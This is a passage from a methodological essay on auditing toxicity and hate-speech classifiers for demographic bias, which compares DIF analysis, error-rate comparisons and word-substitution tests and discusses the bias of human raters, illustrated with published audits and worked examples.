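| Asian | 0.21 | White | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The difference is the comparison group's score minus the focal group's. For the first row it is 0.36 − 0.42 = −0.06, and the negative sign means the classifiers scored the sentence as more toxic when it was about being Muslim. If a single classifier gave these two scores, a website with a threshold of 0.40 would flag "Being Muslim is fun" and publish "Being Christian is fun". At the threshold of 0.80 mentioned earlier, it would publish both, so the bias would have no effect on this sentence.

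The result of a word substitution test depends heavily on the comparison word. The sentences about being Black and being LGBTQIA+ both score 0.31. The first looks slightly favored only because "White" scores 0.33, and the second looks disfavored only because "straight" scores 0.25. If a classifier overreacts to every mention of race, swapping one race for another will show little or no difference in score.

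Word substitution is attractive because it isolates a cause. Two real comments with equal toxicity ratings differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and a DIF analysis can't show which of these differences affected the classifier's score. When an auditor changes only "Christian" to "Muslim" in a sentence, any change in the score must come from that word and how it combines with the rest of the sentence. The auditor still has to assume that the two versions are equally toxic.

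### Five commercial services

Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues used about five million queries to test Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Perspective. They took comments from four datasets and balanced each dataset so that half its comments were toxic, both overall and within each group. The table shows the overall error rates, in percent, on two of the datasets. Civil Comments is the Jigsaw collection described earlier, and ToxiGen consists largely of machine-written sentences that are implicitly hateful and contain no slurs.

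| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: toxic missed | ToxiGen: harmless flagged | ToxiGen: toxic missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 | 1.8 | 39.1 | 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 | 28.1 | 16.4 | 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 | 25.6 | 5.6 | 33.2 |
| Perspective | 3.3 | 20.9 | 1.2 | 75.4 |

(The last figure for OpenAI is probably a mistake. Its reported accuracy of 70.3 percent implies that it missed about 54 percent.)

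Perspective missed a fifth of the toxic comments in one dataset and three quarters in the other. Error rates therefore depend on the comments as well as the classifier, so an auditor who finds equal rates across groups on Civil Comments can't assume they will be equal elsewhere. Perspective may also have had an advantage on Civil Comments, since Jigsaw published both.

Hartmann and colleagues compared groups using the "pinned" AUC, which is calculated on comments about a group mixed with an equal number drawn at random from the whole dataset. Borkan and colleagues had designed their own measures partly to replace it, because it can give misleading results when groups have different shares of toxic comments. Balancing the groups removes that particular problem. On Civil Comments, Perspective's pinned AUC ranged from 86 percent for LGBTQIA+ people to 98 percent for Latinx people, though the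 Latinx figure is based on only 130 comments. Google's was 45 percent for comments about disability, slightly worse than guessing.

Google's service had the most extreme false positives. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people, although half were harmless. Even if it caught every toxic one, it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

The word swaps covered 34 terms in 25,738 sentence pairs built from short templates and 9,190 pairs adapted from real posts. All five services gave higher scores to LGBTQIA+ terms than to their counterparts. The average difference was −0.24 for "gay" but only −0.05 for the label "LGBTQ+", so an auditor who had tried only the label would have missed most of the effect. Terms for Latinx people usually scored lower than terms for white people. Amazon's service showed the largest differences against Muslims and Jews, but only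 in non-toxic sentences. In toxic sentences, the other words had already pushed the score close to its maximum, so the identity term could not raise it as much.

The two methods gave different results for Google. Its error rates had led Hartmann and colleagues to expect a large difference for Muslim terms, but the swaps didn't show one. They suggest that other words, such as "Islam", caused the false positives, but "Islam" was on their list of swapped terms. Google's service may instead score mentions of any religion too high. In a separate analysis of which words raised the scores of wrongly flagged posts, "christians" was among the five words with the strongest effect for Google. If both "Muslim" and "Christian" trigger false positives, swapping one for the other will hide the problem.

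### Flag rates, speech and language models

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google's service and Clarifai's. Their main measure was the difference in flag rates between a majority group and everyone else, which is impact. They didn't compare error rates. For OpenAI's service on the Jigsaw comments, the difference was 0.132 for sexual orientation, 0.074 for gender, 0.051 for ethnicity and 0.033 for disability. Among comments that mentioned both gender and sexual orientation, the difference for sexual orientation rose to 0.171.

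These figures are weak evidence of bias, because raters also labeled a larger share of the comments about gay people as toxic. Achara and Chhabra partly addressed this with a second measure that compares flag rates only among comments that express a negative attitude toward a group. They used another language model to find these comments, and it classified 67 percent of the collection as negative. Comments in such a broad category could range from mild criticism to threats.

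The study found Google's service the fairest of the four, with differences close to those of a program that flags comments at random. Hartmann and colleagues found that Google's service flagged most of the harmless comments in Civil Comments. These results are compatible because a classifier that flags a large share of all comments can't treat groups very differently. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 made Perspective look fairer and Google's service less fair, so the ranking also depends partly on the threshold.

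An audit of spoken language is more careful about what counts as an error. For *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias*, Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues (2025) relabeled 1,954 short English and Spanish audio clips from the MuTox dataset. Three annotators per language judged whether each clip was toxic and which groups it mentioned, then discussed the difficult ones. The team compared four classifiers: a list of toxic words, a neural network trained on text, and two versions of a network trained on both speech and text, one of which received the audio and the other only an automatic transcript.

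The word list and the transcript-only version had higher false positive rates on clips that mentioned a group than on clips that didn't, while the text-trained network and the version with access to the audio had lower rates on clips that mentioned a group. Correcting transcript errors barely changed the false positive rates, which suggests that the bias came from the classifiers. The transcript-only and audio versions both had higher false positive rates on clips mentioning Black people than on clips mentioning no group, and higher rates still on clips mentioning white people.

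These findings are tentative, since Bell and colleagues call the study exploratory and ran no significance tests. The version given the audio was more precise than the transcript-only version but had a lower F1 score, a measure that combines precision with the share of toxic clips caught. It must therefore have caught fewer of the toxic clips, and some of its advantage in false positives may come from flagging fewer clips overall.

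Error rates are hard to interpret for ambiguous clips. The annotators couldn't classify 48 clips even after discussion, and the study counted any flag on one of these as a false positive. Two classifiers flagged none of them, which the study reports as a false positive rate of zero. But if trained annotators can't tell whether a clip is toxic, a flag on it isn't clearly an error. With only 48 clips, seeing no flags is also compatible with a true flag rate of up to about 6 percent.

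Wang and Song's 2026 experiment, described earlier, is the most recent test of this kind on language models used as moderators. It swapped the targets of hateful sentences and measured missed hate speech, not the wrongful flagging of sentences like "Being Muslim is fun".

Word substitution is limited in practice because an auditor has to send new sentences to the classifier. Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of this month, so researchers will no longer be able to test new substitutions on it. Those who have saved its scores will still be able to compare error rates or run a DIF analysis on them.

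### The reply from the DIF side

Supporters of DIF can answer that an auditor who compares error rates also matches comments on the same doubtful human judgments. If raters wrongly label 10 of 100 harmless comments about gay people as toxic, and the classifier flags exactly those 10, the auditor will measure a false positive rate of zero instead of 10 percent.

Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their error rates assume valid labels. When two of them reread 928 supposed false positives from the five services, they judged 2 to 13 percent to be hateful after all, depending on the service, and were unsure about another 9 to 17 percent. For Perspective, these totaled 24 percent. The coders could see which words had raised each score, which may have influenced them, but the share of doubtful labels is still large compared with many of the gaps that auditors look for.

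Comparing error rates also relies on the assumption that the harmless comments in each group are about equally harmless. Hartmann and colleagues note that a group with more borderline cases will have worse error rates even if the classifier is fair. In the three-band example, suppose that only the high band counts as toxic and that the classifier flags both groups at the reference group's rates, 5 percent in the low band and 40 percent in the middle band. Its false positive rate is then 11 percent for the reference group and 20 percent for the focal group, because more of the focal group's non-toxic comments are in the middle band. Matching on all three bands would correctly show no DIF.

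Word substitution does not rely on the labels, but it covers only groups that a sentence names. It therefore cannot address the complaint about African American English, since a comment in dialect may contain no group name to replace. An auditor could rewrite the whole comment in standard English, but this would change many words and perhaps the tone, so the comparison would no longer isolate one cause. In the same sample of false positives, the coders attributed between 1 and 7 percent to dialect, a cause that swapping identity terms could not have revealed.

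The other audits also can't show whether a classifier is biased against particular groups of authors. Achara and Chhabra aimed to check whether classifiers are unfair to content from minority users, but the Jigsaw labels record only which groups a comment mentions. Bell and colleagues told their annotators not to guess who was speaking. A DIF analysis could compare author groups if the auditor knew who wrote each comment and had a fair way to match comments across groups.

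Swapping a word can also change how toxic a sentence is. One real post in the audit by Hartmann and colleagues claims that Jews run the government. Replacing "Jews" with "Christians" means the post no longer repeats an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A classifier that scored the original higher would arguably be right, but the calculation would count the difference as bias. Hartmann and colleagues reduced this risk by also using neutral templates. These average five words, while the comments in their Civil Comments sample average 48, so a classifier that shows no bias on the templates may still react to the same identity terms in longer comments.

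The *Psychometrika* article recommends using both traditions in stages, first psychometric methods to establish that the measurements mean the same thing in every group, and then machine-learning criteria to examine the decisions. In content moderation, this would mean testing the human ratings for group bias before calculating error rates from them. An auditor could then use word swaps to investigate the remaining gaps, at least for groups that the comments name.

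## Whether a classifier's decision can serve as a test item

On an exam, it is obvious what the item is. A moderation system has comments, classifiers and human raters, and an auditor can put more than one of them in the place of the exam question. This choice determines which groups the analysis compares and what a DIF finding means. There are at least four ways to arrange the analysis:

| Arrangement | Groups compared | Source of the match | Meaning of a DIF finding |
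|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier is the item, and comments are the examinees | Comments, by author group or target group | Something outside the classifier, such as human ratings | The classifier flags comments with the same outside rating at different rates |
| Several classifiers are the items, and comments are the examinees | Comments, by author group or target group | The number of classifiers that flag the comment | One classifier treats a group differently from the rest of the panel |
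| The classifier is one more rater beside humans | Comments, usually by target group | The comment's position on a scale built from human ratings | The classifier departs from human raters more for one group than for others |
| Classifiers are the examinees, and comments are the items | Classifiers, for example by developer | Each classifier's results on the whole set of comments | A comment is harder for one family of classifiers than for another |

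### One classifier with an outside match

Most of the examples so far have used a single classifier and matched comments on human ratings. The classifier's flag is not used in the matching, which avoids circularity but leads some psychometricians to deny that the flag is a true test item.

With one classifier, the human rating has to serve as the basis for matching, a role that the other questions fill on an exam. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* points out that a DIF analysis needs examinees' ability to be known, or estimated from anchors, which are items free of DIF. The human rating is the only anchor here, so any group bias in it distorts the result.

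Several items taken from the same classifier may not give an auditor independent evidence. The five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited all return separate scores for sub-categories of harmful speech, and each score could count as an item. But the scores for one comment come from the same provider and probably from much the same training data, so an overreaction to the word "gay" could raise several of them at once. Applying several thresholds to one score doesn't produce independent evidence either, because every comment that scores above 0.8 also scores above 0.5.

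### A panel of five classifiers

A more promising idea is to run several classifiers on every comment and match comments by how many classifiers flag them. The panel of classifiers would then resemble an exam, and the auditor would not need human ratings.

Minatel and colleagues also used classifiers as items, but they scored each prediction as right or wrong, so their θ measured how easy a case is to classify. For θ to represent toxicity, the auditor has to score each prediction as flagged or not flagged.

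Suppose five classifiers follow a Rasch model. The log odds that classifier i flags a reference comment are θ − δᵢ, where θ is the comment's toxicity and δᵢ is the toxicity at which the classifier flags half of the comments. Suppose also that all five overreact to the focal group by 0.7 logits, which doubles the odds of a flag. For focal comments, the log odds are

θ − δᵢ + 0.7 = (θ + 0.7) − δᵢ.

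An unbiased panel would produce the right-hand side if the focal comments were 0.7 logits more toxic. The flags are the same in both cases, so matching comments on the number of flags finds no DIF in any of the five classifiers.

The result is worse if four classifiers share the bias and the fifth has none. If the four serve as anchors, the focal comments appear 0.7 logits more toxic than they are. The fifth classifier flags them less often than that apparent toxicity would predict, so its odds ratio is e^−0.7, or about 0.5. It appears to favor the focal group, although it is the only classifier that treats the groups alike.

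Purification doesn't correct this. The table shows the focal group's odds of a flag divided by the reference group's for five equally strict classifiers. The flag counts include flags from the classifier being tested.

| Comments matched on | Each of the four biased classifiers | The unbiased classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True toxicity | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Flags from all five classifiers | 1.1 to 1.3, depending on the count | 0.5 |
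| Flags after purification | 1.0 | 0.5 |

In the first round, the four biased classifiers have deltas of about −0.5 or closer to zero, which ETS would class as negligible. The unbiased classifier has a delta of 1.6, which would put it in class C if there were enough comments. The auditor drops the unbiased classifier and matches again on the other four, which now show no DIF. The procedure ends there because the list of dropped classifiers has stopped changing, and it has wrongly flagged the unbiased classifier and none of the biased ones.

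### Only relative differences are identified

The problem with the panel comes from a general property of the Rasch model. In *A Statistical Test for Differential Item Pair Functioning*, Bechger and Maris (2015) start from the fact that responses never determine an item's difficulty, because adding the same constant to every person's ability and every item's difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Since the constant can differ between groups, the data determine only how difficult the items are relative to one another within each group.

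DIF is therefore identified only for pairs of items. Write δᵢ,₁ and δᵢ,₂ for item i's difficulty in the two groups. The responses determine

(δᵢ,₁ − δⱼ,₁) − (δᵢ,₂ − δⱼ,₂),

which is the change in the distance between items i and j from one group to the other. If this is not zero, at least one of the two items works differently in the two groups, but the responses cannot show which.

Bechger, Maris and Verstralen (2010), in *A Different View on DIF*, illustrate the consequences with an invented arithmetic test for pupils in the last year of primary school and the first year of secondary school. It has three questions: a subtraction, a calculation that depends on the order of operations, and a sum of fractions. The difference in difficulty between the second and third questions is the same in both groups, but the difficulty of the subtraction relative to them changes. An analyst could use the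 second and third questions as anchors because they form the majority. Teachers might prefer the subtraction because pupils of both ages should find it easy. Both choices fit the data equally well, but half of the secondary pupils would pass the test under one and about 10 percent under the other.

The problem also occurs with real tests. Bechger and Maris analyzed six questions answered by 2,768 Dutch trainee teachers, grouped by earlier education. Three standard methods all flagged the same four questions for DIF. After Bechger and Maris removed two of those four, all three methods stopped flagging the other two and instead flagged a question that had previously passed. Agreement between methods therefore doesn't protect against a bad anchor.

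An auditor can still learn something from a panel. Bechger and Maris give a simple estimate of the difference in difficulty between two items, based on the people who answer exactly one of them correctly. For classifiers A and B, the auditor would count the comments that only one of them flags:

| | Only A flags | Only B flags | Log of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference comments | 100 | 100 | 0 |
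| Focal comments | 120 | 60 | 0.69 |

In this invented example, A's log-odds of flagging focal comments are 0.69 higher than B's, after adjusting for the difference in their strictness on reference comments. This gap is more than three standard errors from zero, and calculating it requires no human ratings. The result could help a website choose between the two classifiers if the website already had reason to think that both flag focal comments too often. Without such a reason, the result could equally mean that A flags too many focal comments or that B misses abuse.

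### When most of the panel is biased

Test makers usually get around this problem by assuming that most items have no DIF, so the ones that do stand out. Purification relies on that assumption because it begins with a score from all the items. Halpin (2022) notes in *Differential Item Functioning via Robust Scaling* that purification stops controlling false positives when about a quarter or more of the items are biased in the same direction. On a panel of five classifiers, two biased in the same direction could be enough to cause this.

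Halpin's alternative treats DIF detection as outlier detection. Each item gives an estimate of how far apart the groups are on the latent trait. Estimates from items without DIF differ only by sampling error, while DIF shifts an item's estimate away from the others. The method starts with a value near the median of these estimates and updates it, giving each item less weight the further its estimate lies from the current value. An item whose estimate lies beyond a cutoff gets no weight and counts as showing DIF.

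The robust method doesn't require the analyst to choose anchors in advance, but it can break down if half or more of the items are biased. The worst case is when the biased items all have bias of the same size and direction. If exactly half of the items are biased in this way, the model fits equally well when the biased items are treated as sound and the sound items as biased. Halpin simulated this case with 16 items and 500 people per group. The robust method kept false positives at an acceptable level until seven items were biased, and it handled large proportions of biased items much better than Mantel-Haenszel did.

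Bias is less damaging when items are biased in different directions. In Halpin's analysis of ten questions about children's learning in Fiji and Vietnam, six showed DIF in difficulty. This exceeds the theoretical limit, but the DIF didn't consistently favor one country, and the data still clearly supported a single estimate of the difference between the groups.

Suppose the two groups' comments are equally toxic. In the five-classifier panel, the four biased classifiers each estimate a gap of 0.7 logits, and the unbiased one estimates zero. The median is 0.7, so the robust method would discard the unbiased classifier. If only two classifiers were biased, the median would be zero and the method could work.

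*Differential test functioning via robust scaling* (Halpin, 2024) proposes comparing a plain estimate of the group gap, which uses every item, with a robust one that gives less weight to items with DIF. Normally, the difference between the two shows how far DIF has distorted the comparison of groups. On this panel, however, the robust estimate (0.7) is further from the true value of zero than the plain average (0.56). If all five classifiers were biased, both estimates would be 0.7, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that DIF had not distorted the comparison.

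Other ways of choosing anchors have the same weakness. *Anchor Point Selection* (Strobl, Kopf and colleagues, 2021) aligns the two groups' scales by maximizing the Gini index, a measure of inequality, so that the differences between groups are concentrated in a few items. In this example, the criterion favors the wrong alignment. Aligning the scales on the four biased classifiers leaves one difference of 0.7 and four of zero, for a Gini index of 0.8, while aligning them on the unbiased classifier leaves four differences of 0.7 and one of zero, for an index of 0.2.

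#### Why the assumption suits exams better

Most questions on a professionally written exam are plausibly unbiased. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025), a study of school test questions, 2.7 percent of the questions favored boys by at least one delta unit and 3.3 percent favored girls by that much. These figures alone don't prove that the other questions are unbiased, because a bias shared by all the questions would look like a difference in ability. But the writers and reviewers had tried to keep such bias out, which is a reason beyond the statistics to trust most of the questions.

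Toxicity classifiers have no comparable history of joint review, and they probably share a source of bias. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that all five services reacted to LGBTQIA+ terms because they reproduce a pattern in training datasets, which overwhelmingly label sentences containing words like "gay" as hate speech. In HateXplain, a public dataset of posts used in the audit, annotators had labeled 85 percent of the sentences containing the neutral identity terms under study as hate speech. Developers have also used Perspective's scores as training labels, so some classifiers on a panel may have inherited its errors.

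The services' bias against LGBTQIA+ terms is close to Halpin's worst case, except that its size varies between services. A panel could show which services react more strongly to these terms than others, but not that they all overreact. A panel may be more useful for terms about Muslims and Jews, for which Amazon's service stood out.

Adding classifiers doesn't necessarily help. Bechger and Maris say the belief that items with DIF are a minority is an opinion that data can't prove or refute, and note that the same items may be a minority on one test and a majority on another. For example, a panel might have three unbiased classifiers and two biased ones. If the auditor adds two more that share the biased pair's training data and its bias, the biased classifiers become the majority.

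The auditor could instead choose an anchor for a substantive reason, as the teachers did with the subtraction question. A list of swear words that contains no group names can't flag a comment for using the word "gay". But it would be a poor anchor if one group swore more in friendly conversation, or if the abuse aimed at that group contained few swear words. Someone would have to check this with human judgments, which the panel was supposed to make unnecessary.

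### The classifier as another rater

An auditor who adds the classifier to a pool of human raters, as Sachdeva and Boudol did with nine language models, can't detect a bias that the classifier shares with the human raters.

The same is true of Hait's *aiDIF* package, in which an item can show large DIF under both human and AI scoring without any additional shift from the AI. The identification problem also returns if the auditor estimates the human and AI scales separately, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero point for each group, which adds the same constant to every item's apparent shift. The package can estimate and remove this constant, but only by assuming that most items have no AI-specific group effect. If a language model rated comments about Muslims 0.7 logits too high on all ten questions of the Berkeley survey, the package would treat the 0.7 as a difference between scales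 and report no shift. Fixing the comments' positions at their human values avoids this, but then the result depends entirely on the human ratings.

### Classifiers as examinees

Computer scientists often reverse the roles, treating each classifier as a test taker and each case as an item. Minatel and colleagues cite earlier work of this kind, which found that a classifier's estimated ability correlates strongly with its accuracy. A DIF analysis would then compare groups of classifiers. It might show that a comment in African American English is harder for one developer's classifiers than for another's of equal overall ability. If such comments were equally hard for every classifier, the analysis would show no DIF, even if all the classifiers were unfair to the people who wrote them.

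Two studies adapt the arrangement to fairness by changing the trait. *fl-IRT-ing with Psychometrics to Improve NLP Bias Measurement* (2024) proposes treating a language model's bias as the trait and the entries in a bias benchmark as the items. A typical entry tests whether a model prefers stereotypical language to a non-stereotypical alternative. The analysis can identify entries that fail to separate more biased models from less biased ones and show whether a benchmark detects subtle bias or only severe bias. It also estimates a model's bias better than the share of biased answers does, because it accounts for which entries received those answers.

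*Fairness Evaluation with Item Response Theory* (2024) evaluates predictive models on a set of individuals. The trait is a model's ability to make fair predictions, and each individual has a difficulty and a discrimination, like an exam question. For each individual, the study plots the models' results against their ability. If the curve is flat, models with more ability do hardly any better on that person, which the study takes as a sign that the unfairness comes from the case and not from a particular model.

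For moderation, an item could be a pair of sentences that differ only in the group they name, and a classifier would pass if it made the same decision on both. The trait would be even-handedness, and the auditor could rank classifiers by it. This would measure demographic bias directly, but it would not be a DIF analysis, because the demographic groups are part of the items. The ranking could also mislead, because a classifier that flagged everything would pass every item.

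The small number of available classifiers is a further limit. In Bechger and Maris's simulations of a 30-item test, samples of fewer than 500 people per group were too small to detect even moderate DIF between two items. An auditor has plenty of comments but is unlikely to find 500 independently developed toxicity classifiers of each of two types.

### Comparing versions of a changing classifier

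The usual DIF procedure depends on the test as well as the item. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018) describes DIF analysis as checking an item against a score that the test producer controls and designed to measure a particular construct. The producer normally has a written specification of what the test should measure. Every examinee gets the same item, and the producer can reuse it with new groups to check an earlier finding. If the item shows serious DIF, the producer can replace it with another from the item bank.

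Moderation services have no common specification. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services' categories differ and that some providers don't define them clearly. To compare the services, they selected the categories that best matched each dataset's labels and used the highest score among them. A panel built this way may measure several traits, so one service's apparent DIF could come from a broader definition of abuse.

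The classifier also changes. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out that companies frequently retrain toxicity services, partly to correct biases. They used a newer version of Perspective to rescore text produced by the language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark, and the models' ranking changed. Retraining could also change a DIF result. A website that uses a language model as a moderator can change the item without retraining, by rewriting the policy instructions it gives the model.

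A test maker who rewords a question has to treat it as a new item. The equivalent for an auditor is to report the classifier's version, the policy and threshold in force, and the date of the test. This isn't always possible, since three of the five services that Hartmann and colleagues examined disclosed no date for their model. Results don't always change quickly, however. Hartmann and colleagues got consistent results when they ran their group comparisons and word swaps in March and April 2024 and again in June and July.

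An auditor can also keep a fixed set of human-rated comments and run every new version on it, treating the old and new versions as a pair of items. Any bias in the human ratings affects both versions in roughly the same way, so it largely cancels out of the comparison. If the Mantel-Haenszel ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.4, the new version is less likely than the old one to flag focal comments, relative to reference comments. That is an improvement only if the old version flagged focal comments too often, which the comparison alone can't show. The auditor should keep the comments private, because a developer who trained on them could improve the result without making the classifier fairer on other comments.

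## Whether human ratings mean the same across groups

Matching comments on human ratings works only if two comments with the same rating are equally toxic, whichever groups they involve.

The reference and focal groups each have 1,000 comments, 800 benign and 200 toxic. Raters label 10 percent of the benign reference comments toxic, but 25 percent of the benign focal comments. They label 90 percent of the toxic comments correctly in both groups. The classifier flags 90 percent of the comments that raters labeled toxic and 5 percent of the rest.

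| Comments matched on | Reference comments flagged | Focal comments flagged | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label: not toxic | 37 of 740 (5%) | 31 of 620 (5%) | 1.0 |
| Label: toxic | 234 of 260 (90%) | 342 of 380 (90%) | 1.0 |
| True status: benign | 108 of 800 (13.5%) | 210 of 800 (26.3%) | 2.3 |
| True status: toxic | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 163 of 200 (81.5%) | 1.0 |

The classifier flags 37 percent of all focal comments and 27 percent of all reference comments. It flags benign focal comments almost twice as often as benign reference comments. The Mantel-Haenszel ratio for the two true-status bands together is 1.9, or −1.5 on the delta scale, which is at the edge of ETS's class C. An auditor who matches on the labels instead of true status sees the gap in overall flag rates disappear and concludes that it arose only because the focal comments were more toxic.

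The same audit would make a fair classifier look biased. If a classifier flagged 90 percent of the truly toxic comments and 5 percent of the benign ones in both groups, it would flag 64 percent of the reference comments that raters had labeled toxic, but only 45 percent of the focal ones. It would seem to miss more toxic comments in the focal group because a larger share of the focal comments labeled toxic are benign.

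More comments of the same kind would not help the auditor. Suppose that the raters treat both groups alike, but 350 of the focal comments are toxic instead of 200. The raters would then label 0.9 × 350 + 0.1 × 650 = 380 focal comments toxic, as before, and the classifier would flag the same number. This time the classifier really would have no DIF. With one label and one flag per comment, the auditor can't distinguish the two situations, so evidence about the raters has to come from somewhere else. Researchers have mostly looked for it by changing what raters know about the author or by changing who the raters are.

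### Telling raters about the author

Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, used software to estimate the dialect of tweets from their vocabulary. In a widely used collection of about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive". A classifier trained on these labels classified 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent of those in white-aligned English. These error rates treat the labels as correct, so the classifier had added to any bias already in the labels. An audit that compared tweets with the same label would have found this added bias.

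Sap and colleagues also ran their classifiers on a separate collection of 56 million tweets, where tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely to be classified as offensive or abusive. Treating this gap as bias assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. They state this assumption in a footnote but don't test it.

Their experiment on raters avoids that assumption by using the same tweets in every condition. They collected five ratings for each of 1,351 tweets under three conditions. Some raters saw only the text, others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was prompted to consider the author's likely race. When asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone, raters who saw only the text answered "yes" 42.5 percent of the time, compared with 33.1 percent for those who saw the dialect and 30.1 percent for those prompted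 to consider race. The odds of a "yes" were therefore 1.7 times as high with the text alone as with the prompt about race.

The experiment shows that a rating depends on more than the text, but not which rating is right. The extra information may have corrected a misreading or made raters reluctant to criticize Black authors. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that raters' wish not to seem prejudiced could have influenced the answers.

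### Changing the raters

If gay and straight raters agree about most comments but not about comments that mention gay people, then the same rating can't mean the same level of toxicity to both groups. Even if the two groups agree about every comment, their ratings may not be sound, because they may share a bias.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) compared three pools of American raters: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of raters who were neither. Five raters from each pool rated each of 25,500 comments from the Jigsaw collection, two thirds of them chosen because they mentioned African American or LGBTQ people. Overall, the pools were almost equally strict. The LGBTQ pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 1.04 times the control pool's, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool.

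The pools differed more on particular comments than in their overall averages. For about 12 percent of the comments, a specialized pool's average was at least one point higher or lower than the control pool's on a four-point scale, with differences in both directions. One comment sarcastically predicted that people would call a man who shot two police officers mentally ill instead of a terrorist, because he was white. All five control raters called it toxic, and none of the African American raters did. Another comment pointed out that a killer was Black and the victims white. None of the control raters called it toxic, but all five African American raters did. Opposite differences like these cancel in an overall odds ratio, as opposite biases can in the Mantel-Haenszel ratio.

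Some of the 12 percent must be due to chance, since each average comes from only five people. The study had no second control pool to show how often two similar pools differ by a full point. The 12 percent may also understate the differences between groups in the wider population. Raters had to answer at least 75 percent of the screening questions correctly and saw an explanation after each mistake, which probably taught them a common standard. This may be one reason the 2021 survey described earlier found a much larger odds ratio, 1.64, between LGBTQ+ participants and others.

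Goyal and colleagues also trained a classifier on each pool's ratings. One comment supported the LGBT cause and objected to the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The classifier trained on the control pool scored it 0.52, and the one trained on the LGBTQ pool scored it 0.12. The comment isn't typical, because it was among those on which the two classifiers differed most. But it shows how disagreement between raters can affect what a website publishes.

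Sachdeva and colleagues found that Black raters in the Berkeley corpus were more sensitive to abuse of their own group. Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *ModelCitizens*, found the opposite for some groups. Three members of the targeted group and three outsiders rated each of 6,822 posts, and the two sets of raters reached different verdicts on 27.5 percent of them. Outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than group members to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, but lower ratings to posts about Asian people.

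Part of the reversal may come from the question Suvarna and colleagues asked, which was whether a post would be toxic to the target group. Outsiders had to guess how other people would react and may have overestimated the offense. The posts also came from ToxiGen, whose sentences are mostly machine-written, while the Berkeley comments came from social media. Whatever the reason, an auditor can't correct for raters' identities by assuming that outsiders always underestimate or always overestimate harm.

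*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest comparison, using 135,556 labels from the Berkeley corpus. For each combination of a rater characteristic and a target characteristic, such as atheist raters and posts about disabled people, it compares the labels from raters who have the rater characteristic with the labels other raters gave the same posts. This requires no assumption about which labels are correct. The labels differed significantly in 900 of 1,950 combinations, or 46 percent, although most of the differences were mild.

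They then gave a language model, Solar, each human rater's demographic details and had it answer as that person. Its labels differed significantly in only 65 of the combinations. In the 36 combinations where both the people and Solar showed a difference, the strength and direction of the human differences were unrelated to those of Solar's (a correlation of −0.1). An auditor who lacked Muslim raters therefore couldn't replace them by telling Solar to answer as a Muslim. Solar was small by current standards, so newer models may imitate people better.

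In their analysis of rater race in the Berkeley data, Ostrowicki and Plisiecki appear to have used each comment's Rasch score as the outcome. That score is the same for every rater of a comment, so any link between it and a rater's race would come from which comments each rater happened to receive. Their finding that race matters only slightly is therefore weak evidence that raters of different races judge comments alike.

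### Beliefs as well as demographics

It may be better to divide raters by their attitudes than by demographic group. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate five posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, five in African American English and five that contained swear words. Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. The gap between Black and white raters was much smaller, with average ratings of 3.85 and 3.59 out of 5.

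Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in the dialect somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. An auditor who checked the labels by comparing Black and white raters could therefore find nothing wrong, even if both groups rated the dialect too harshly or conservative raters of both races raised the average rating.

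Sap and colleagues also compared Perspective's scores with the ratings. For anti-Black posts, the scores' correlation with ratings of racism was 0.29 among raters who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 among those who scored low. The difference just missed significance at the 5 percent level, so it is only weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflect one group's attitudes more than the other's.

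*Who and What?* (2026) gives even less support to demographic explanations of toxicity ratings. Only two rater characteristics predicted the ratings in all three splits of the data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post, and whether the rater thought it should be removed. But these are close to being toxicity ratings themselves, so they do little to explain why people disagree.

### Measurement invariance

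Psychologists have a formal test for whether answers mean the same thing in different groups, called a test of measurement invariance. It requires several questions about the same underlying judgment. For each question, the model is

rating = ν + λ × perceived hatefulness + error,

where ν, the intercept, is the expected answer when perceived hatefulness is zero, and λ, the loading, is how much the answer rises with each unit of it. The researcher fits the model to both groups and adds restrictions one at a time:

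1. Configural invariance: the same questions measure the same factors in both groups.
2. Weak invariance: the loadings are also equal.
3. Strong invariance: the intercepts are also equal.
4. Strict invariance: the amount of error is also equal.

Unequal intercepts correspond to uniform DIF and unequal loadings to nonuniform DIF. Comparing groups' average levels of perceived hatefulness requires strong invariance, but not strict invariance.

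*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) applied the test to 170 people's answers to detailed questions about one hateful post and one neutral post. It compared raters aged 18 to 33 with older raters. The data were consistent with equal loadings (p = 0.36) and equal intercepts (p = 0.82) across the two groups, but not with equal error (p < 0.001).

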